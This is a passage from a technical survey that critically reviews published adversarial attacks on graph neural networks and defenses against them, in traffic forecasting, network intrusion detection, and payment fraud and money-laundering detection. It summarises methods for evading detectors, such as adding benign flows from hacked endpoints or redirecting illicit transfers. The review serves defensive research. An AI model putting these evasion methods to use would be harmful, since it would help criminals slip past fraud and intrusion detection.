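
The attack computes the gradient of the squared error with respect to every existing weight, changes the weight with the largest gradient, and repeats. The number of steps is half the combined number of links at the target's two ends. The main victim model, SEA, is a GNN whose input for each node includes that node's row in the table of weights, so changing a weight directly changes the model's input.

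The table gives the correlation between predicted and true weights. Each run had ten target links, and the figures are averages over ten runs.

| Network | No attack | Random changes anywhere | Attack anywhere | Random changes near the target | Attack near the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm neurons | 0.42 | 0.41 | −0.12 | 0.36 | −0.11 |
| Worm metabolism | 0.66 | 0.66 | −0.14 | 0.57 | 0.04 |
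| Co-authors | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Student messages | 0.52 | 0.49 | −0.22 | 0.46 | −0.12 |

Unlike in the sign-flipping tests, random changes anywhere in the network had almost no effect, so nearly all the damage came from how the attack chose its changes. An attacker who could change only the links around the target did nearly as well as one who could change any link. On the co-author network the restricted attacker did better, so the greedy search must miss some good changes, as TGA's did on LKML.

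The objective makes negative correlations like these more likely. A model that tends to predict values near the average overestimates light links and underestimates heavy ones. Pushing each prediction further in the direction of its error can then make the model predict higher weights for light links than for heavy ones.

Pu and colleagues don't give the step size, so it is unclear how small the changes were. They also rescale each weight $w$ to $e^{-1/w}$ before the attack, so equal steps change the original weights by different amounts. If the attack adds 0.05 to a rescaled weight, 10 messages become about 22, while one message becomes 1.15, which isn't a possible count. Their description includes no rounding step. The attack can also pick the same link repeatedly, so the limit on the number of links doesn't limit how much one weight can change.

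The altered graphs also raised the errors of three other prediction methods more than either baseline did. This suggests that an attacker doesn't need to know the victim's model, although the attack computed its gradients with full access to SEA.

*PEANUT* (2026) injects new nodes and chooses the weights of their edges, without changing the existing weights. Some of the new weights may be negative, and the attack assumes that the model uses the altered table as it is. In a network whose weights are message counts or distances, which can't be negative, a check for negative values would block part of the attack.

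### Bonds in molecules

In a molecular graph, the nodes are atoms and the edges are bonds. *Analyzing Learned Molecular Representations for Property Prediction* (2019) describes each bond by 12 entries that record its type (single, double, triple or aromatic), whether it is conjugated, whether it belongs to a ring, and its spatial arrangement.

Published attacks that change relation types, signs or weights are hard to find. *Adversarial Attack on Hierarchical Graph Pooling Neural Networks* (2020) attacked molecule classifiers by changing node attributes and by adding or deleting edges. Edge changes did more harm than node attribute changes, and combining the two did the most. The attack did not change bond types, such as by turning a single bond into a double bond.

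Chemistry partly explains this. In ethane, each carbon atom has one bond to the other carbon and three to hydrogen. If an attacker only changed the carbon–carbon bond to a double bond, each carbon would have five bonds, one more than it normally forms. To produce a valid molecule, the attacker would also have to remove two hydrogens, which gives ethene. Ethene is a substance with different properties, so a changed prediction would be correct. Standard software also computes the 12 entries from the structure, so an attacker would need access to the stored table, and not just the ability to submit a molecule, to falsify an individual entry.

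Molecules also show that the distinction between edges and attributes depends on how a program stores the graph. *Classifier-free graph diffusion for molecular property targeting* (2023) treats the absence of a bond as another bond type, so deleting a bond is an attribute change, just like turning it into a double bond.

### A narrow body of evidence

With the usual encoding, only three of these attacks have experiments that change attributes while leaving the edges in place. FlipAttack and balance-attack flip signs, and IGA-LWP changes weights. An earlier attack by Godziszewski and colleagues erased signs, but Zhu and colleagues describe its main results as proofs that the problem is computationally hard. There are surely other attacks that change attributes, including attacks on the measurements in network traffic records. Even so, most experiments on typed, signed and weighted graphs add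 or delete edges.

The three papers on flipping signs are also not fully independent evidence. Kai Zhou of the Hong Kong Polytechnic University is an author of all three, and two of them concern the same attack.

In all three attacks, the attacker falsifies the same quantity that the model predicts, such as the sign or weight of an edge. None of them was tested on a model that predicts labels for nodes and uses edge attributes only as part of its input, such as one a bank might use to detect fraudulent accounts from payment amounts. All three attacks also treat the graph as static. The student network began as a log of timestamped messages, but Pu and colleagues collapsed it into one total per pair.

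## Tests under the constraints of traffic, computer networks and payments

An ordinary criminal can't edit a bank's records, and so couldn't carry out many of the attacks described so far. Studies of particular applications start from what an attacker controls and work out which parts of the graph the attacker could change.

| Application | What the attacker controls | What they could change | What stays fixed |
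|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic forecasting | Some road sensors | Those sensors' readings over time | The road graph |
| Intrusion detection | One or more hacked machines | New connections, and some measurements of their own connections | Other machines' connections |
| Payments | Their own accounts | Recipient, amount and time of their own future payments | Other people's payments |

### Traffic forecasting

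The nodes in a traffic graph are usually road sensors, and the edges link sensors near each other. Speeds are node attributes that change every few minutes, so the graph is dynamic even though its edges are fixed.

Liu, Liu and Jiang (2022), in *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Spatiotemporal Traffic Forecasting Models*, attacked a model that reads one hour of speeds and predicts the next. The attacker knows the model and the past readings and can falsify 10% of the sensors. The future speeds are still unknown at the time of the attack, so the attacker can't compute the model's true error. The attack uses the model's own forecast, plus a little random noise, as a stand-in for the truth. It then has two steps:

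1. Compute how strongly each sensor's readings affect the error, and choose the most influential 10%. The choice can change over time.
2. Take five gradient steps that increase the error, changing only those sensors and keeping each reading within a set limit of its original value.

On PeMS-BAY, a network of 325 sensors in the San Francisco Bay Area, the attack raised the average error from 1.98 to 6.13 miles per hour, roughly tripling it. The abstract reports a 67.8% degradation, but that figure is the increase divided by the error after the attack, not before it. On METR-LA, with 207 sensors in Los Angeles, the error rose only from 6.35 to 7.94.

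The choice of sensors mattered little, since the error still reached 5.90 when Liu and colleagues used the same method to falsify the readings of randomly chosen sensors on PeMS-BAY. The error reached 4.56 when the attacker had to use a surrogate model.

The attack is less practical than the paper's title suggests. The limit on each change is 0.5 on a speed scale of 0 to 1, so the attacker can change a reading by half the range. If speeds range from 0 to 80 miles per hour, a sensor that measures 65 could report 25. Liu and colleagues call the limit imperceptible to humans, but an operator might well notice 32 sensors misreporting by that much. The attacker also needs access to more than 32 sensors, because the chosen ones change over time.

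In *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Graph-Based Traffic Forecasting*, Zhang (2026) objects to this way of testing. Falsifying a sensor's readings takes physical or network access, so a real attacker would control only a few sensors. They would also have a local goal, such as making one route look slow so that drivers avoid it. Such an attack barely changes the average error across the network. If the error rises by 10 miles per hour at 5 of 325 sensors, the average rises by only 0.15 miles per hour.

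Zhang's attack has no limit on the size of each change. Instead, it makes the false readings resemble a real traffic jam. It pushes the forecast for the target road toward a low speed, while penalizing readings that differ from the average of their neighbors and readings that change abruptly. For a sensor's speeds $z$, the penalty for abrupt changes is

$$|z_t - 2z_{t-1} + z_{t-2}|$$

A steady fall from 60 to 50 to 40 has a penalty of 0, while readings of 60, 60 and 30 have a penalty of 30.

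In tests on five forecasting models and three datasets, the attack increased the error on the target road severalfold but barely changed the average error across the network. By default, however, the attacker knows the model and controls the sensors on the target road and next to it. Even a good model should predict a jam if the road's own sensors report one, so part of this result comes from false input rather than a weakness of GNNs.

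Errors at sensors the attacker has not altered are better evidence of such a weakness. In an example from Liu and colleagues, falsifying 10% of the sensors lowered accuracy by 60% at those sensors during the morning peak and by up to 47% at their neighbors.

Some evidence suggests that attackers could falsify sensor readings. Zhang cites research showing that electromagnetic signals can make a loop detector, the most common type of road sensor, register a vehicle that isn't there or miss one that is. Zhang also cites work that used false data to make traffic-signal control cause congestion. Both lines of research concern the systems around a forecasting model, not the model itself.

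### Intrusion detection

An intrusion detector looks for malicious traffic on a computer network. In its graph, the nodes are machines or individual ports on them, and each edge is a flow, a record of one connection's duration, byte and packet counts, and similar measurements.

*Problem space structural adversarial attacks for Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Venturi, Stabili and Marchetti, 2024) assumes that the attacker has hacked at least one machine and doesn't know the detector's parameters. The attacker can easily add flows, since a single packet is enough to create one. Deleting a flow would require access to the equipment that records traffic, which is usually well protected. Attackers can sometimes fake another machine's address, but many networks block this, so the paper doesn't test it.

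The attacks targeted two detectors: E-GraphSAGE, which classifies the edges directly, and LineGraphSAGE, which turns each flow into a node and links flows that share an endpoint. The data came from CTU-13, which contains botnet traffic, and ToN-IoT, which contains attacks on internet-connected devices.

| Attack | Size | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Increase the duration, bytes or packets of malicious flows | Up to 1,024 units each | Little effect on either detector |
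| Add benign flows from hacked endpoints | 1 to 20 per endpoint | E-GraphSAGE missed most CTU-13 botnet traffic after one; LineGraphSAGE usually caught less than half after more than five |
| Add malicious flows from hacked endpoints | 1 to 20 per endpoint | Detection fell, but sometimes recovered as the flows accumulated |
| Send benign flows to new endpoints | 1 to 1,000 new endpoints | E-GraphSAGE mostly withstood fewer than 100 |

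The changes to measurements did lower the detection rate of a random forest, a standard model that examines each flow separately, to about 10% on CTU-13.

Adding connections therefore worked much better than altering them, but the comparison is uneven. The changes to measurements were fixed amounts chosen without regard to the detector, and 1,024 extra bytes are trivial in a large download. The added flows also have their own measurements, which the detectors combine with those of nearby flows. The experiment shows only that one simple way of changing edge attributes fails, and an attack that used gradients to choose the measurements might do better.

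Venturi and colleagues write that a single new communication is usually enough to hide malicious traffic. In the experiment, this means adding one flow from every hacked endpoint, where an endpoint is a combination of address and port. For the botnet Neris, the attack added 13,755 flows to hide 20,284 malicious ones. For Menti, it added 201 to hide 204. If an endpoint's only flow is malicious, adding a benign one makes half of its flows benign.

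This ratio may also help explain why the attack failed on denial-of-service traffic, which floods a target with requests. Venturi and colleagues suggest that the attacker had too few hacked endpoints (202), but Menti had 201. A more likely reason is that each denial-of-service endpoint averaged about 23 malicious flows, so adding one benign flow changed little. That doesn't fully explain the failure, though, because even 20 benign flows per endpoint had almost no effect.

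The researchers simulated the added traffic by rewriting the addresses in recorded flows. A real attacker would have to reuse the port of each malicious connection for a benign one, which is possible on a machine they control but takes more work than sending one extra packet.

In *Defending Network Intrusion Detection Systems Based on Graph Neural Networks*, Galli, Venturi and colleagues (2026) repeated the attacks on E-GraphSAGE. The detector caught all of Menti's malicious flows on clean data, but an average of 2.7% across the five tests that added 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 benign flows per endpoint, so it caught at most 14% in any one of those tests. Three of the five authors had also worked on the 2024 study, so this is not an independent replication.

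Zhao and Hassan (2026) found in *A First-Principles Evaluation of Graph-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* that far fewer added edges can be enough. They rebuilt five detectors, four of which use snapshot sequences, and tested them on four datasets with an attack that uses gradients to choose which edges to add. Before the attack, the detectors caught malicious connections in eight combinations of detector and dataset. Adding two edges in total, not two per endpoint, hid all of these connections in three of the eight combinations, and adding up to 20 hid them all in six. The attacker needs gradients from the detector or from a good surrogate model.

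Zhao and Hassan also doubt that these detectors are ready for use. None of the 18 combinations they replayed could raise an alert as events arrived. Changing only the snapshot length shifted average precision by 38% on average. Average precision measures how well a detector ranks malicious connections above normal ones, and it suits data with few attacks. Because the detectors are so sensitive to their settings, it is hard to predict how well the attack would perform against one that a company had tuned for its own network.

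*GIANT* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches in Venturi's comparison. It adds flows without altering existing traffic, first selecting the new flows' endpoints and then optimizing their measurements. Zhao and colleagues report that the attack transfers between detectors that build their graphs differently, which matters because an outsider is unlikely to know how a company builds its graph.

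### Payment fraud and money laundering

On a public blockchain, nobody can edit a past transaction, and every new one costs money. *The Feature-Space Illusion* (Frankart, Simonetto and Cordy, 2026) builds these limits into an attack on Ethereum fraud detectors. The attacker can't set a detector's inputs directly, because software computes them from the transactions. The attacker must instead find valid new transactions that produce the desired inputs.

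Changing an account's features by making payments is harder than changing a number in a table. Suppose a detector uses an account's average payment, and the account has made ten payments averaging $500. To bring the average below $300, the fraudster must add eight payments of $20. But this also raises the number of payments from 10 to 18, and the detector may use that number too.

Frankart and colleagues used gradients to guide the choice of transactions and tested the attack against seven GNN designs, using 633,244 real transactions among 30,231 addresses. The attack succeeded 78.4% of the time against GATv2, which learns how much weight to give each neighbor. It took two or three transactions, and their cost was negligible compared with the proceeds of the fraud. Attacks failed 85.2% of the time against GraphSAGE, which combines information from a sample of neighbors and was also an accurate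 detector. Attacks designed for one model transferred poorly to others, so a fraudster who doesn't know the detector's design would probably do worse.

Money launderers can also choose the route the money takes, because they control several accounts. *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis* (Heijmans, Bilgi and colleagues, 2026) tests an attacker who redirects illicit transfers to other accounts involved in laundering. The senders, amounts and times stay fixed, so the attacker can't change any edge attributes. The model treats each transfer as a separate edge, even when there are several between the same two accounts.

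The attacker knows the model and which transfers are illicit. As in TD-PGD, the attack adjusts probabilities by gradient steps, then draws sets of actual changes (here 50) and keeps the most damaging one. Unlike TD-PGD, it also assigns each transfer a probability for every possible new recipient.

The data are synthetic. In the smaller dataset with more laundering, the test period contains 1,611 illicit transfers, and the attacker can choose among 6,357 accounts. Redirecting half of the illicit transfers lowered average precision (which the paper calls PR-AUC) by up to a fifth on the two datasets tested this way. Redirecting 5% or fewer lowered it by less than 5%. Random redirections lowered it much less. On a second model, redirecting half of the transfers lowered it by about 3% on one dataset and 24% on the other.

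Attacks did far more damage when they were not restricted to illicit transfers and laundering accounts. An attacker who could redirect 10% of all transfers to any account lowered average precision by 39% to 70%, depending on the dataset. Random redirections alone lowered it by 19% to 64%. In the smaller dataset with more laundering, 10% of all transfers is about 86,000, mostly between innocent customers, while half of the illicit transfers is about 800. Much of the extra damage therefore comes from changes that a launderer could not make.

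Even the restricted attacker has some unrealistic freedom. The test treats all accounts involved in laundering as one cooperating group, although separate criminal groups might not trust each other with their money. The rules also don't require an account to have the money it sends. Suppose A, B and D in the four-account network are laundering money together, and the attack redirects A's $900 payment from B to D. B would still pay C $800 at 15:00 without having received the $900. A real launderer would have to find the money elsewhere or change the later payment too.

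A defender might also monitor the number of payment loops, since launderers often send money in circles. Heijmans and colleagues tested this in a separate experiment on artificial graphs, where the attacker could redirect 10% of all edges. When they penalized the attacker for changing the number of loops between two or three accounts, that number changed much less, but the attack remained almost as harmful. Counting short loops would therefore be a weak defense against this attacker.

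*Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks* (Choi, Kim and Whang, 2024) also studies cooperating fraudsters, but in spam reviews, fake news and medical insurance rather than payments. The simulated gangs add new nodes to hide several fraudsters at once, and a single model generates the attributes and edges of all the new nodes together.

None of these studies tests changing the amount of an existing payment or delaying it, although these are the most natural changes in a payment network. Heijmans and colleagues propose comparing such changes with redirections in future work.

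### Ordinary evasion and crafted attacks

The experiments in all three applications use recorded or synthetic data. Heijmans and colleagues state that they did not interact with live financial systems or real bank transactions. GNNs do run in real products; Liu and colleagues, for example, cite work on predicting arrival times in Google Maps. But these experiments can't show whether anyone has attacked a deployed GNN.

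Criminals change payment networks to avoid detection. Heijmans and colleagues list documented tactics, such as splitting large transfers, sending money through intermediaries and keeping payments below reporting thresholds. These tactics show that launderers can change amounts, times and recipients and find it worthwhile, but not that they design these changes to mislead a GNN. For example, someone who sends $9,900 to stay below a $10,000 threshold is responding to a known rule and can do so without using a model's gradients.

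Ordinary laundering tactics can still mislead a GNN, even when they aren't designed to. *The Impact of Realistic Laundering Subgraph Perturbations* (Clark, 2025), a bachelor's thesis, simulated three of these tactics on synthetic data without using any information about the model. The simulated launderers could add intermediaries, merge accounts or split them, but could not adjust the times of the altered transfers. The table shows the results for two versions of a GNN, GIN and PNA, at the highest level of each tactic. Recall is the share of laundering transfers that the model catches.

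| Tactic | Change in number of laundering transfers | GIN F1 | GIN recall | PNA F1 | PNA recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 73.3% | 71.4% | 76.4% | 70.0% |
| Add intermediaries | +80% | 57.8% | 45.4% | 64.2% | 50.4% |
| Merge accounts | −51.5% | 49.3% | 47.2% | 55.6% | 48.3% |
| Split accounts | +181% | 79.2% | 71.0% | 76.8% | 65.4% |

Clark concludes from the F1 scores that merging does the most damage and that splitting slightly helps the GIN model. Measured by recall, however, adding intermediaries and merging accounts were about equally effective at hiding transfers, and splitting barely changed the share of transfers that GIN detected.

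The F1 scores are misleading because the tactics change the number of laundering transfers. If there are 100 at first, GIN's recall and precision imply that it catches about 71 and raises 23 false alarms. After splitting, there are 281, and GIN catches about 200, still with 23 false alarms. A larger share of its alerts is now correct, which raises F1, although each transfer is about as likely to be caught as before. Merging reduces the number of laundering transfers, which lowers precision.

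Splitting accounts is therefore a poor tactic on its own against GIN, because the launderers make nearly three times as many transfers and trigger nearly three times as many correct alerts. Splitting worked better after intermediaries had been added to 60% of the transfers, lowering GIN's recall from 50.5% to 42.7%.

These tactics changed much more than a crafted attack would need to. At the highest level, adding intermediaries altered 89% of the laundering transfers, while in Frankart's tests two or three well-chosen transactions were often enough to mislead GATv2. The studies use different data and models, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but they illustrate why evidence of ordinary evasion is a poor guide to how few changes an attacker needs.

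Ordinary laundering tactics can also lower a deployed model's recall, so a fall in recall would not prove that an attack was crafted. Investigators could compare the launderers' changes with random changes of the same kind and number, as Heijmans and colleagues did in simulation. If the launderers' changes fooled the model much more often, that would suggest that someone had designed them to fool it. But a bank can make this comparison only for laundering it eventually discovers, and the most successful attacks are the least likely to be discovered.

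## Defenses and how well they have worked

Most defenses tested on dynamic graphs try to find false edges and ignore them. This is hard because genuine edges can also be unusual, and a defense that ignores too many of them can do more damage than the attack.

### Two filters from static graphs

Researchers have adapted two defenses that *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues, 2023) describes as among the most popular for static graphs.

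SVD-GCN replaces the table of edges with a low-rank approximation, a simpler table that keeps only the strongest patterns. Suppose three users have all edited the same three pages, and an attacker adds a false edit by the first user to a fourth page. Keeping only the strongest pattern gives the nine genuine edits values between 0.96 and 1.07, and the false one 0.39. The false edit counts for less, but a genuine edit in its place would also have received 0.39.

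Some defenses remove edges between dissimilar nodes, on the assumption that real neighbors tend to be alike. Jaccard-GCN divides the number of attributes two nodes share by the number that at least one of them has. In a citation graph, two papers that share two of ten distinct words score 0.2, and Jaccard-GCN deletes the link between them if that is below its threshold. GNNGuard makes a similar comparison inside the model, using the cosine similarity of the two nodes' representations.

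Lee and colleagues adapted both methods to TGN for comparison with their own defense, T-SHIELD. TGN-SVD merges the training stream into one static graph, approximates that graph, and uses the resulting values to weight each interaction in the training loss. False interactions then count for less in the loss, but they still change the node memories. TGN-Cosine removes an interaction if the two nodes' current representations differ too much.

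### How T-SHIELD works

T-SHIELD filters interactions by the model's own predictions. During training, the model scores each interaction from 0 to 1 for how likely it is, and T-SHIELD leaves out those that score below a threshold. Early scores are unreliable, so the threshold starts low and rises along a cosine curve. In its usual form, the threshold at step $k$ of $K$ is

$$\tau_k = \tau_s + \tfrac{1}{2}(\tau_e - \tau_s)\big(1 - \cos(\pi k / K)\big)$$

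On the Wikipedia dataset, Lee and colleagues set the starting value $\tau_s$ to 0.6 and the final value $\tau_e$ to 0.9, so the threshold is 0.75 halfway through training.

The second part of T-SHIELD discourages sudden changes in a node's representation, in case some false interactions pass the filter. It adds a term to the training loss that rewards similarity between a node's representation $h_i(t)$ and the one at its previous interaction, at time $t_i^-$:

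$$L_{\text{tmp}} = -\sum_{(u,v,t)} \sum_{i \in \{u,v\}} e^{-0.01\,(t - t_i^-)}\, \cos\big(h_i(t),\, h_i(t_i^-)\big)$$

The exponential gives less weight to interactions that are further apart in time. The Wikipedia timestamps span 2.7 million units in a month, so they are in seconds. If the formula uses them unscaled, the weight falls to 0.55 after one minute and 0.0025 after ten, so the term affects only edits made in quick succession.

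The table gives TGN's MRR under T-SPEAR with a 30% budget.

| Dataset | No attack | Attack, no defense | TGN-SVD | TGN-Cosine | T-SHIELD, filter only | T-SHIELD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 80.5 | 60.0 | 58.1 | 59.6 | 75.3 | 76.1 |
| MOOC | 61.8 | 48.2 | 50.1 | 45.2 | 54.5 | 53.9 |
| UCI | 44.2 | 41.6 | 46.5 | 43.2 | 44.7 | 45.4 |
| Bitcoin-OTC | 48.3 | 45.2 | 48.2 | 43.2 | 46.8 | 47.2 |

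T-SHIELD recovered 79% of the lost mean reciprocal rank (MRR) on Wikipedia and 42% on MOOC. The abstract reports a gain of "up to 11.2%", but that is the average over three datasets and three budgets. The largest gain was 27%, on Wikipedia. Nearly all of the improvement comes from T-SHIELD's filter. TGN-Cosine did worse than no defense on three of the four datasets. Lee and colleagues say that similarity is a poor test when edges join different kinds of nodes, since a user need not resemble the pages they edit.

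On UCI, T-SHIELD and TGN-SVD both scored higher than the undefended model did without an attack, so they must do more than undo the damage. The filter was also poor at telling false interactions from real ones on UCI. Its AUC under T-SPEAR was 0.62, compared with 0.86 on Wikipedia, and under random insertions it was 0.53, barely better than guessing.

The test also favors T-SHIELD in two ways. Lee and colleagues tuned its thresholds against T-SPEAR and random insertions, the same attacks they used in the test. T-SPEAR also adds the interactions that a TGN scores lowest, which are the ones T-SHIELD removes.

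### When the defense did more damage than the attack

*LoReTTA* tested the same defenses on TGN and got very different results. The table gives the MRR for two of the attack's deletion rules, again with a 30% budget.

| Defense | Wikipedia, degree rule | Wikipedia, cosine rule | UCI, degree rule | UCI, cosine rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.2 | 54.1 | 17.5 | 15.4 |
| TGN-SVD | 41.0 | 46.0 | 34.0 | 34.3 |
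| TGN-Cosine | 27.6 | 17.9 | 8.1 | 7.6 |
| T-SHIELD | 10.3 | 9.6 | 6.0 | 6.1 |

With T-SHIELD, the Wikipedia score fell to about 10, compared with 54 to 66 for the attacked model without a defense. Most of the drop from the clean score of 80.5 therefore came from the defense. If the test used 100 false candidates per true link, as Lee and colleagues did, guessing would score about 5, so the defended model had learned almost nothing on UCI.

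TGN-SVD, by contrast, roughly doubled the score on UCI and recovered about 60% of the performance lost to the attack. This contradicts the paper's claim that the attack withstands all four defenses tested (the fourth is T-SHIELD's filter alone). However, the undefended model scored 32 to 36 on UCI in the paper's tests of attackers with partial knowledge, so different settings could explain some of the gain.

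*LoReTTA* explains T-SHIELD's failure by reporting that only about 30% of the interactions it filtered out were false. The attack replaces 30% of the training interactions, so about 30% of the attacked data is false, and a filter that deleted interactions at random would do equally well. If the budget instead covers deletions and insertions together, as the paper's constraint says, only 15% of the attacked data is false and T-SHIELD did twice as well as chance.

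The filter's poor accuracy alone can't explain a score of 10. In the same paper, TGN still scored about 49 to 53 after simple rules deleted 30% of the clean Wikipedia edits, so the filter probably removed much more than that. A filter that removes nearly everything would also have an accuracy close to the overall share of false interactions, which fits the 30%.

The thresholds could have caused this. After the attack deletes important interactions, the model may be less confident about the genuine ones that remain. A final threshold of 0.9 could then discard many of them, leaving the model less to learn from and lowering the scores further. *LoReTTA*'s description of the defenses gives no thresholds, so it isn't clear whether the researchers reused the old ones or tuned new ones.

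Tuning might not have helped, because the procedure of Lee and colleagues measures validation performance only on interactions that the filter keeps. Those interactions are already likely under the model, so a filter can score better by discarding the difficult ones.

To judge whether the test was fair, we would also need to know how many interactions T-SHIELD removed and how it scores on unattacked data. Without these numbers, the result shows that T-SHIELD can fail badly under a new attack, but not that a well-tuned version would.

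### Can detectors find the false interactions?

A defender could also run an anomaly detector before training. *LoReTTA* tested four that need no labelled examples of attacks. MIDAS looks for sudden bursts of similar edges, F-FADE models how often pairs of nodes interact, and AnoEdge-L and AnoEdge-G look for unusually dense groups of edges. The paper calls the attack undetectable because no detector scored above 0.7 on both precision (the share of flagged interactions that are fake) and recall (the share of fake interactions that are flagged).

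The fair baseline for a detector is random guessing. Flagging half of all interactions at random gives a recall of 0.5 and a precision equal to the share of interactions that are false. If 21% are false, guessing has a precision of 0.21, so a detector that reached 0.7 in both precision and recall would be more than three times as precise.

The true share was probably close to that. The researchers set each threshold to maximize the share of false interactions caught minus the share of genuine ones flagged. Flagging nothing gives zero, so the best threshold does at least as well as guessing, and its precision is at least the share of all interactions that are false. The lowest precision is 0.26, so at most about 26% of interactions were false in that test. A share of 21% would fit if they also ran the detectors on the validation and test data, which the attack leaves clean.

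| Detector | Dataset and deletion rule | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-FADE | Wikipedia, degree | 1.00 | 0.28 |
| F-FADE | UCI, degree | 0.98 | 0.44 |
| AnoEdge-G | UCI, Jaccard | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| MIDAS | Wikipedia, cosine | 0.26 | 0.70 |
| Random flagging of half | Any, if 21% are false | 0.21 | 0.50 |

F-FADE caught only about 9,000 of roughly 33,000 false Wikipedia edits, but it raised almost no false alarms, so a site using it would know that something was wrong. AnoEdge-G did even better on UCI under the Jaccard rule, which deletes messages sent when the set of most important nodes changes. Its scores imply that, in a stream of 1,000 messages with 210 false ones, it would flag 176 false messages and 95 genuine ones. Deleting every flagged message would lower the share of false messages from 21% to about 5%, but would also delete 12% of the genuine messages.

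The paper also reports the area under the precision-recall curve, which doesn't depend on a threshold, and treats values around 0.5 as evidence that the attack is hard to detect. But 0.5 is above chance on this measure, because random guessing would score about 0.21, compared with 0.5 for AUC. Of the 40 values, 35 are above 0.30, and the highest is 0.83.

"Undetectable" is therefore too strong, though a real defender would do worse than the reported precision and recall. The researchers chose the threshold in a way that requires knowing which interactions are false, and a defender wouldn't know that. A defender also wouldn't know which detector to trust, since AnoEdge-G worked well on UCI but not on Wikipedia.

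### Detection tests for TD-PGD

Sharma and colleagues tested whether TD-PGD changes the quantities that two existing detectors monitor. The first detector, based on DynGEM, looks for large changes in node representations between consecutive snapshots. The difference in these changes before and after the attack was statistically significant in 40 of 117 combinations of model, network and budget.

The researchers conclude that the attack mostly evades detection, but the 117 cases include many with tiny budgets. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the difference was significant for five of the nine pairs of model and network, including the four with the largest falls in AUC. The difference was never significant for DySAT, which was usually harder to attack.

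The second detector, NetWalk, groups edges by their representations and flags those far from every group. Its scores changed significantly in only five cases, all on Radoslaw, and four of them involved EvolveGCN. The listed results for EvolveGCN on UCI stop at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, so they don't cover the larger budgets at which the attack did the most damage.

A significance test is also an indirect way to measure detection, because it checks whether two averages differ, while a detector has to pick out a particular snapshot or edge. A small but consistent difference can be useless to a defender even if it is statistically significant, and a single snapshot can be obviously suspicious without changing the average much.

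Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that frequency-based detectors might catch their attack, because its constraint limits only how fast the graph changes. This is worth testing, given F-FADE's results against *LoReTTA*.

*Leveraging Vulnerabilities in Temporal Graph Neural Networks via Strategic High-Impact Assaults* reports two measures of stealth for its own attack, and lower is stealthier on both. The structural measure is 0.014 for its attack, 0.025 for T-SPEAR, and 0.012 for random changes. The rate of temporal order violations is 0.4% for its attack, 1.3% for T-SPEAR, and zero for random changes. Random changes score best on both measures, yet T-SHIELD's filter recognized random insertions on Wikipedia with an AUC of 0.85. Low scores on these measures are therefore poor evidence that a defense would miss an attack.

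### Training on attacked graphs

Instead of removing false edges, a defender can train a model to tolerate them. In adversarial training, each step first looks for a harmful change to the graph and then adjusts the model to predict correctly despite it:

$$\min_\theta \max_{\hat G \in \Phi(G)} L_{\text{train}}\big(f_\theta(\hat G)\big)$$

This takes a lot of computation. Using TD-PGD at every training step, for example, would add 50 gradient computations per target to each update. Training with an attack that needs less computation might leave the model vulnerable to stronger attacks.

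In traffic forecasting, Liu and colleagues report that adversarial training with their own attacks made models considerably more robust. Such training tends to help most against attacks similar to those used in training, so the result is weaker evidence of robustness against an attack like Zhang's, which imitates a real traffic jam.

Work on other dynamic graphs is sparse. In 2024, *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Discrete Time Dynamic Graphs* said that researchers had not yet discussed robust training of GNNs on such graphs. AdaNet, from 2022, learns which neighbors to trust in an event stream, but according to Lee and colleagues, its tests used small amounts of noise, such as outdated links, rather than deliberate changes to the graph's structure.

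### Edge attributes need a different repair

Deleting a suspicious edge can be the wrong response when the attacker has changed only its attribute. In the earlier example of a weighted mean, deleting the edge whose weight the attacker had reduced would move the score from −0.01 to −1, further from the correct value of 0.11. The defender has to estimate the original weight or limit how much the model relies on it.

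Estimating original values is difficult too. Restoring the balance of an attacked trust network had barely improved predictions, so Zhou and colleagues proposed BA-SGCL, which trains a model to keep its internal representations balanced instead of repairing the graph. They report that it withstands attacks better.

Robustness to random noise doesn't guarantee robustness to attack. RSGNN was built to withstand noisy edge signs, but with 20% of the signs flipped, it did only slightly better than SGCN under FlipAttack and worse under balance-attack.

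A defense by Ioannidis, Marques and Giannakis (2020) for graphs with several relation types learns how much weight to give each type. This could help if an attacker corrupts some types but not others, such as refunds but not payments, and would help less if the false edges are spread across all types. Mujkanovic and colleagues include this defense in their catalogue of 49, but it is not one of the seven they attacked.

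Another defense is to apply rules from the application, such as checks of relation types or account balances. These rules need no training and rarely reject genuine data, but an attacker can learn to satisfy them. *On the Security Risks of Knowledge Graph Reasoning* describes an attack that does this.

In intrusion detection, a defender could run a GNN alongside a random forest and act on an alert from either. In tests by Venturi and colleagues, changing a flow's measurements barely affected the GNN, and adding flows doesn't affect a random forest. To evade both models, an attacker would have to change measurements and add flows, though that may not be much harder on a hacked machine.

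### Why a defense needs an attack designed against it

A defense can look strong simply because it was tested with attacks that were not designed for it. Mujkanovic and colleagues designed adaptive attacks, which take the defense into account, for seven static-graph defenses they had chosen before running any experiments. On average, the measured robustness was about 40% lower than under non-adaptive attacks, and almost half of the defenses did worse than an ordinary GCN.

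Jaccard-GCN was easy to defeat. The attacker only has to add false edges between nodes similar enough to pass its filter, and the first working attack took about half an hour to develop.

Breaking SVD-GCN took the researchers about three days. Attacks such as Nettack used up their budget on edges that the defense's low-rank approximation removed, and gradients through the approximation were unstable. During the search, the researchers replaced the approximation with a simpler calculation that weights each possible edge by how well it fits the graph's main patterns. This let them search for harmful edges that the approximation would keep, many of which were links to well-connected nodes. When they tested the resulting graphs on the unmodified defense, changing 2% of the edges in Cora-ML lowered its accuracy to below 24%.

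An adaptive version of T-SPEAR would be simple to build because the attacker already has a TGN that scores every possible interaction. The attack could choose the lowest-scoring pairs above T-SHIELD's threshold instead of the lowest-scoring pairs overall. For example, if four candidate pairs score 0.02, 0.30, 0.65 and 0.95 and the threshold is 0.6, T-SPEAR would choose the first pair, which T-SHIELD would remove, while the adaptive version would choose the third. T-SHIELD could still be useful because more plausible interactions may do less damage, but only a test could show how useful.

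| Defense | Did the tests include an attacker who knew the defense? | Result |
|---|---|---|
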